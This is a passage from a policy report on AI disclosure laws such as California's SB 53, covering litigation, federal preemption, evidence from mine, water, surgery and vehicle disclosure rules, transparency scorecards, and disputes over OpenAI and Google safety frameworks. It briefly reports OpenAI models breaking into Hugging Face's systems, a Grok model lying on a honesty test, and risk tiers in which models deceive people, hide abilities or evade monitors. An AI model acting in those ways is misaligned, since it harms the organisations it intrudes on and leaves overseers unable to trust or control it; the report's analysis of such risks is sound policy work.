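Each side can also use the comparison between training data and ingredients. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology likens the summaries to food labels, and notes that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. But the tobacco companies in *Reilly* won a case about ingredient lists. How much a list reveals depends on its detail. "Flour, sugar and butter" doesn't give away a cake recipe, but exact proportions might. Most of the twelve topics in AB 2013 call for something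 like a list without proportions, though naming an obscure and valuable data source could reveal more.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech advocate that litigates First Amendment cases, filed a brief supporting California rather than the company. In the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that companies' control over information about their models leaves the public unable to make informed choices, and that courts should be lenient when reviewing laws that require accurate product information.

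The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, since the twelve topics are only a minimum. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and the law remains in force. xAI has published a disclosure that lists broad categories of data, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

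The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so it may not settle the constitutional questions, whoever wins. Its reasoning will still matter for SB 53. If the court applies *Zauderer*, California can defend factual safety disclosures fairly easily. If it follows *X Corp.*, developers will have a reason to challenge the parts of the frontier laws that require them to explain their judgements.

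### A drug-pricing case with consequences for AI

The Supreme Court may change the rules first, in a case about drug pricing. Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, says the state interprets this as requiring a narrative account of every major factor behind the decision. Oregon publishes reports online, and can publish even trade secrets if officials decide this is in the public interest.

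The Ninth Circuit upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny in August 2025 and rejected the property claim. According to the industry association's petition to the Supreme Court (PhRMA, 2026), the appeals court held that drug makers can't reasonably expect secrecy because they choose to work in a "highly regulated" market. AI developers could argue that they differ because few rules applied to them when they built their earlier models, but this argument will weaken with every new AI law.

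xAI filed a brief supporting the drug makers in March 2026. On 22 June the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case, as Moreno (2026), in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, reported. Morgan, whose organisation opposes the Oregon law, cites an estimate that the Court goes on to accept about 70–75% of cases in which it makes such a request. That is a figure for being heard, not for winning.

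A ruling for the drug makers could remove the main precedent behind Bernal's decision. The ruling's effect on SB 53 would depend on its grounds. A decision about trade secrets would have little effect because SB 53 allows redaction, but one that subjected all compelled explanations to strict scrutiny would threaten the requirement to publish frameworks.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

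The federal government has opposed state AI laws on different grounds. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department litigation task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

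An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal law. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

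The Justice Department's first prominent target was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against the law, which an official said forced companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on an injunction. The state had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026), so the case gives little guidance on how judges would treat the federal arguments.

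In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerned a disclosure law for frontier AI developers, such as SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those laws are less attractive targets, partly because several leading developers have supported state disclosure rules and the administration has become more worried about dangerous models.

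Congress could override state AI laws much more reliably than a lawsuit could. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 again called for a light national framework that would displace existing and future state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan June draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in exchange, bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The benefit to the public would depend on details such as incident deadlines and penalties. A federal duty to publish a framework would add little to what California already requires, and the ban could stop Illinois's audits just as they were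 due to begin.

Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July, went well beyond disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Introducing a bill doesn't suspend state law, so developers still have to comply with it.

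### Voluntary access for the federal government

Claude Mythos Preview led the administration to consider federal checks on new models. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, said the administration was studying an order that would allow models with major security implications to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump issued in June 2026 was much weaker. According to CSIS, it set up a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government access to their models before release.

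The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These let officials try a model themselves, with less risk of informing attackers or rivals than publication carries. xAI has such an agreement even though it is fighting in court against a public summary of its training data.

A company can decline to take part in a voluntary testing scheme, and outsiders can't see what the tests found or whether anyone acted on the results. The government can also apply pressure in other ways. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In September an ethics watchdog sued for records of the federal review of frontier models, which it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog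 Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. State laws, by contrast, require large developers to publish the rules they say they follow.

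## Measured effects of disclosure laws in other industries

Court rulings don't establish whether disclosure laws make anyone safer, and the frontier AI laws are too new to provide evidence. Economists have studied the question in other industries, usually by comparing changes in conduct at firms a law covered with changes over the same period at similar firms it didn't cover. This removes the effect of anything that touched both groups, such as a recession, but the comparison can mislead if something else happened to only one group at about the same time as the law.

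### Mines, gas wells and drinking water

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator already published these records on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines the rule didn't cover. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%.

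Investors probably drove the change. When an especially serious breach appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the regulator's website, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse.

The study's main weakness is its timing. An explosion at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by a listed company, killed 29 miners three months before the act became law and may have alarmed listed owners more than private ones. Operators also report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could be under-reporting. Still, the study suggests that it matters where a disclosure appears. A safety framework on a developer's website is more like the regulator's database than the SEC filing, because few people who make decisions about the company have a routine reason to open it.

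Fracking companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas, which also brings toxic, salty wastewater to the surface. From around 2010, many US states made them disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested whether nearby rivers and streams became cleaner. They combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019, and compared watersheds that had fracking with nearby ones that didn't. After the rules took effect, concentrations of four salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9–14%, although the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant.

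The most convincing of the favourable studies is on fracking disclosure rules, because the researchers could measure water pollution without relying on company reports. Salt levels usually spike three to six months after drilling begins, and that spike shrank by 22% after the rules took effect. Pollution didn't fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. States chose when to adopt the rules, so they may have been reducing pollution in other ways too, but controlling for other fracking rules didn't change the result.

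Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement to public pressure. Local news coverage, protests and volunteering at anti-fracking groups all increased after the rules took effect, and water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that pollution fell, because newspapers and activists aren't spread at random. The finding is also hard to apply to AI, because people who live beside a well have a strong reason to find out who drilled it, while the risk of an AI catastrophe is spread over everyone, so no particular town has a reason to organise.

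Since the late 1990s, US water systems have had to give customers an annual report that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. In a 2008 study of Massachusetts, Bennear and Olmstead separated larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every household, from smaller ones, which only had to make it available. Before the rule, large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years. Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

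*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) used records of more than 46,000 water systems from 1990 to 2001. It found that mandatory disclosure reduced health violations by about 33% for at least four years. The requirement to disclose mattered more than whether suppliers mailed their reports, posted them online or published them in a newspaper.

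The two studies differ on why this happened. The Massachusetts study suggests political pressure, since customers can't easily switch water suppliers and the suppliers already knew about their own violations. The national study leans towards the explanation that preparing the reports led managers to find and fix problems, because the effect didn't vary with customers' demographics or political affiliation. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but if it is correct, disclosure can improve conduct even when hardly anyone reads it, which would support part of the California Report's prediction about AI developers.

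The underlying records are also incomplete. Baker and colleagues cite a federal audit which estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to the national database, but only about 16% of failures to monitor or report. Earlier research also found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid detecting violations. Some of the recorded improvement may therefore reflect incomplete records rather than cleaner water. An AI developer that can choose its own tests has even more room to avoid detecting problems.

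### Surgery report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors knew more about their patients than the states' data captured. Surgeons could therefore improve their rates by declining risky cases.

Suppose a hospital operates on 900 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 100 sicker ones, of whom 20% die. Its death rate is 3.8%. If it turns the sicker patients away, the rate falls to 2%. But if 30% of those patients die without surgery, total deaths rise from 38 to 48.

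Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the records of 1.77 million elderly heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994. They used heart-attack patients because hospitals can't easily choose which ones arrive. After the report cards appeared, patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were about 4–5% less ill, measured by hospital use in the previous year, than the trend elsewhere would predict. Heart-attack patients as a whole were no healthier.

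Sicker heart-attack patients returned to hospital with heart failure more often, with the rate rising by about 2.3 percentage points compared with a base of 9.4%. In one version of the analysis, they were also more likely to die. But the death rate among people who had bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had studied only people who had surgery and concluded that the report cards worked.

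One benefit of the report cards was that severely ill patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to help them. The data cover at most the first four years, and poor surgeons might later have improved or stopped operating. Dranove and colleagues therefore don't conclude that report cards are always harmful. They suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, so that hospitals have less control over which patients are counted.

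AI developers largely choose what to test for. A fixed set of tests for every frontier model, including those used only internally, would give them less room to leave out tests or models. New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a related weakness, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

### The disputed success of restaurant grades

For years, restaurant hygiene grading was the favourite example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C in 1998, with the letter displayed in the window. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospitalisations for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure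 through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

Ho and his colleagues came across the problem while planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle. They expanded the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness then fell across Southern California as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". Correcting the statistical model reduced the estimated benefit to about zero.

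Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, defended the comparison with the whole state. They accepted that the fall in Los Angeles wasn't significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it would make the benefit very hard to distinguish from the end of an outbreak. The critics didn't re-examine the other findings on hygiene scores and customers' behaviour, so those still stand.

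More recent evidence supports the claim that customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, in which posting hygiene scores online reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive another. However, *Fudging the Nudge*, which examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in how grading works. The Transparency Policy Project summarises two of them as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistency among inspectors in New York.

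The dispute also showed why the effect of a law on rare harms is hard to measure. A few outbreaks account for most hospitalisations, and Ho and colleagues found that researchers running a short study can therefore easily mistake one outbreak for the effect of a law. More careful methods avoid that mistake but lack the statistical power to detect even a large benefit.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

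Automated driving is the closest technical parallel to frontier AI because companies test and update complex software in public, report their own failures and treat many of the details as secret. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered them to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

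NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report serious crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver-assistance system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A crash counts as serious if it caused a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, or if someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into monthly reports if they caused property damage and met certain other conditions.

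NHTSA loosened the rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days to file the most urgent reports, up from one (Mayer Brown, 2025). They no longer have to duplicate another company's account of the same crash or file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and they often don't have to report minor damage. NHTSA estimates that paperwork fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Some of the lost reports probably had little value, since many involved another driver hitting a stationary car.

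NHTSA kept these rules when it applied to renew the programme in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejected requests to add near-misses, total mileage and independent checks, mainly because of the burden on companies. It also announced plans to turn the order, which lasts three years at a time, into a permanent regulation.

This system is still stricter than the state AI laws in several ways. A company must report an alleged crash before verifying the facts, and must update the report if it learns something important. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's AI law. NHTSA can also check police records, news stories and customer complaints for crashes that companies failed to report. A state office would struggle to find equivalent records for an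 AI model that misbehaved inside a company's own network.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports each month, but it doesn't collect mileage, so readers can't calculate crash rates from them. If one company has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 5 in 500,000 miles, the second has fewer crashes but five times as many per mile. NHTSA says it didn't design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison. It uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and can request mileage during an investigation.

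Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo, which has logged over 127 million automated miles, had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It also included an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four to eight times as often as humans, but that estimate relied on a guess at how far the cars had driven.

Companies may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Without the narrative, readers often can't tell whether the software caused the crash. Electrek reported that Tesla was the only operator to redact every narrative. In March 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep further data on eight incidents confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

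In May 2026, Tesla refiled its older reports and released the narratives of all 17 crashes. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, at least two happened while a remote human operator was driving, including one in which the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence. Knowing that a human was driving changes how a reader should interpret the crash, and it is hard to see how a competitor could use that information. The rules had allowed Tesla to redact the narratives, and the public got them because Tesla changed its mind. The state AI laws also let developers make the first decision about what to redact.

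### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near-misses, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and publish the anonymous accounts in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days,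 but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The system gives up some accountability to encourage candour. Passengers can't use it to find out which airline has the most near-misses, and because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may only mean that more people are willing to report. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have improved too, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

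When an airliner crashes, though, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes a detailed investigation that names the airline. The state AI laws, by contrast, keep even serious incidents out of public view. They also don't separate the office that learns from mistakes from the one that punishes them, as aviation does. Illinois, for example, requires developers to send incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developers. An AI version of NASA's system could collect near-miss reports from individual engineers, but it would have the same problem with anonymity as the states' annual incident reports.

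### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil attribute the success of disclosure laws to a cycle. People receive information in a form that fits a decision they already have to make, and they choose differently. The company then notices and has a reason to improve. Their model case was the Los Angeles restaurant grade, which diners saw just as they decided where to eat.

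In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure seldom helps people make better decisions. People face so many disclosures about unfamiliar decisions that they skip most of them and misunderstand the rest, and simplifying the documents helps little when the decision itself is complicated. In their view, lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because they cost the government almost nothing and seem to solve the problem, and these rules can take the place of ones that would work better.

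Ho and colleagues point out that the restaurant study had impressed both camps, and even these sceptics had once called it an effective "emblem of simplification". The study's loss of credibility weakens the optimistic case, but the sceptics' argument is mainly about ordinary people. The more successful disclosures probably worked through investors, journalists and activists, or through the managers who compiled the figures. An AI disclosure law could therefore work even if almost no chatbot users opened a system card.

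The cases point to three conditions that make success more likely.

| Case | Comparable figures | Frequent events | Readers who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Yes | Yes | Investors can sell |
| Fracking | Partly | Yes | Residents can protest |
| Drinking water | Yes, with gaps | Yes, across many systems | Customers can press officials |
| Bypass surgery | Yes, but hospitals could manipulate them | Yes | Patients and insurers can choose |
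| Restaurant hygiene | Partly, as inspectors vary | Inspections yes, outbreaks no | Diners can go elsewhere |
| Automated vehicles | No, without mileage | Yes | Regulator can investigate |
| Catastrophic AI risk | No | No | A few regulators and large customers |

Comparability is the easiest condition to improve. AI developers can use different tests and set different thresholds for danger, whereas water suppliers all measure the same contaminant against the same limit. Regulators could require some common tests, but developers can train their models to pass a well-known test, much as surgery report cards gave hospitals a reason to protect their published figures. The common tests would have to be replaced regularly, and an outsider would have to run some of them without warning.

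The rarity of AI catastrophes is harder to overcome. Suppose one would happen on average every 20 years without a disclosure law, and that a law halves the risk. The chance of having no catastrophe in ten years would be 61% without the law and 78% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law worked, and waiting for enough catastrophes to run a proper study is unacceptable.

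Officials could instead count less serious events that might precede a catastrophe, such as models evading a safeguard during testing. If the industry reported 400 in one year and 320 the next, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. But developers might have looked less hard or reported less, and fewer small failures don't guarantee a lower risk of a large one. The fracking study used independent water samples, so its results didn't depend on how hard companies looked or how much they reported. The nearest equivalent for AI would be outside testers with access to developers' models, including those used only internally.

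The third condition depends on who would respond to bad news. Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but customers who cancel an AI subscription remain exposed to any catastrophe the model causes. Regulators have a better reason to act on everyone's behalf, but they need the legal authority to do so. The EU AI Office can restrict a model it considers dangerous, whereas Californian officials who read an alarming summary under SB 53 can't order the developer to stop using the model.

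## Audits of what AI developers publish

Few outsiders can test a frontier model before its release, and hardly any can see how a company uses one internally, so most independent checks on AI developers start with the documents they publish. Researchers score each company's documents against a checklist. These audits provide good evidence of whether a document exists, how detailed it is, and whether it agrees with the company's other documents, but they can't establish that the document is true or that anyone at the company acts differently because of it.

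### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few such scorecards that go back several years. Its founders wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they wanted to encourage developers to share more information. The index has 100 indicators, each a question about a company's flagship model. In the latest version, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use. One question is whether the company has disclosed its risk thresholds, and another is which outsiders evaluated the model before release.

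For each indicator, the researchers define in advance what counts as enough information, and a company gets a point if it meets that standard. Companies can discuss their scores with the researchers before publication. The scores measure openness, not safety, so a company earns as much for disclosing an alarming test result as for disclosing a reassuring one.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
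|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies prepared for the index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, public documents for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. Companies that had to write a report for the index published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The later fall is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. The researchers also had to search for the information themselves when companies didn't submit a report. Several didn't, including Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points.

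These changes probably don't explain the whole fall. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports and still lost 29 and 14 points, respectively. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest. The evidence therefore supports a real decline at some companies, but the scores of 58 and 41 were not measured in the same way.

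Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models. They published many safety and capability tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on.

The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. That would count against the California Report's prediction of a "race to the top". Rishi Bommasani worked on both documents. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that disclosure works better when buyers can ask questions and switch to another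 seller.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It came out just before California's SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline for judging the law but doesn't show its effects.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does cover the law's first five months. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing policies.

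Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, only Meta had improved and four had declined. These grades are little evidence for or against SB 53, since they also reflect matters the law doesn't cover, such as military contracts.

As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks. The reviewers still thought the documents had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Four of the five companies had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

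This index depends much more on judgement than the transparency index does. Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute publishes only the average grades, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is a matter of opinion and not a safety practice.

Mistral's F for safety frameworks also shows the limits of grading from public documents. The institute urged the company to publish a full framework. But Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the reviewers couldn't read.

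Having a framework is no longer unusual. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published a framework. It is harder to determine whether companies follow their frameworks, and since January 2026 that has also been a legal question in California.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

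The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model can remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't sure the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

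The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, argued that the rating also triggered the requirement in OpenAI's framework for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken both its framework and the law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability,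 but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points to a tension within the system card. OpenAI says in the introduction that it is activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

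Outsiders could compare the framework's wording with the rating and safeguards that OpenAI listed. They couldn't see how independently the model had worked inside the company, or how OpenAI's staff had understood the clause before a release depended on it. An internal memo showing that staff already interpreted the clause the same way would help OpenAI a great deal if it dated from 2025, but much less if it dated from the week of the release. The attorney general could demand such records in an investigation. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

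Google faced a similar accusation that month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced model for seven days, though only Google knew which model had produced the published score.

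### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of danger. For loss of control, a tier 1 model can deceive people in narrow situations when prompted, while a tier 3 model could evade human control without monitors reliably detecting it.

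The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the system cards of OpenAI's next major releases: GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none in any of the four categories and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating, "Critical", for cybersecurity. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched the legal requirements.

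Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, but it is less clear whether OpenAI had promised to publish them. In the framework, OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It defines none for harmful manipulation, so the accusation is weak on that risk.

The accusation is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that the results go into the report that California requires. SB 53 required it to publish a summary of any such estimate for Astra, and if it made none, it is hard to see how it followed its own framework. OpenAI might reply that it had covered the subject under other headings, such as AI self-improvement, which is in the Preparedness Framework and which the newer document counts as part of loss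 of control. Readers of the system cards can't tell whether the company did the assessment and left it out, did it under another name, or never did it.

### Why companies gain by writing vaguely

xAI's experience shows what a precise promise can cost. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the company risked only embarrassment, but outsiders could catch the discrepancy easily because the promise contained a number. Had xAI promised "appropriate levels of honesty", there would have been nothing to catch.

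Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a published promise faces legal risk as well as embarrassment. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that it will want to skip a certain safety test. If it promised the test in precise terms and then skips it, outsiders have a 50% chance of proving a breach, which would cost the company $20 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. The promise then has an expected cost of $2 million (0.2 × 0.5 × 20). If vague wording cuts the chance of proof to 5%, the expected cost falls to $200,000. A company that considers only money will write precisely only if doing so earns extra trust from customers and officials worth at least $1.8 million.

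Higher penalties alone can make this worse. If a proven breach cost $40 million, the advantage of vague wording would double to $3.6 million. Higher penalties would still discourage companies from breaking precise promises they had already made, but would also discourage them from making new ones. To counter the advantage of vague wording, a state could require specific content, so that a vague document was itself a breach, or large customers could refuse to buy from companies that published vague documents.

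The changes companies have made since late 2025 only partly fit this incentive, because many frameworks became broader even as some commitments weakened.

| Company | What it added | What it loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commitments to third-party audits | Dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds |
| OpenAI | A legal framework that includes manipulation and loss of control | Weakened its pause pledge; qualified its use of risk tiers |
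| Google DeepMind | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Weakened its pause pledge |
| Meta | More detail on how it identifies risks | Weakened its pause pledge |

This pattern can mislead anyone who scores frameworks by counting topics. A company that added a chapter on manipulation and deleted a promise to pause would probably score higher, even though it had committed to less.

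Anthropic's example is the most instructive because it had endorsed SB 53 and made some of the strongest promises. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI's legal framework has the same weakness, since the company promises "appropriate" safeguards without tying any particular one to a tier. This arrangement exposes a company to less legal risk for its most demanding promises than for its mildest ones. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still apply to the voluntary documents, however.

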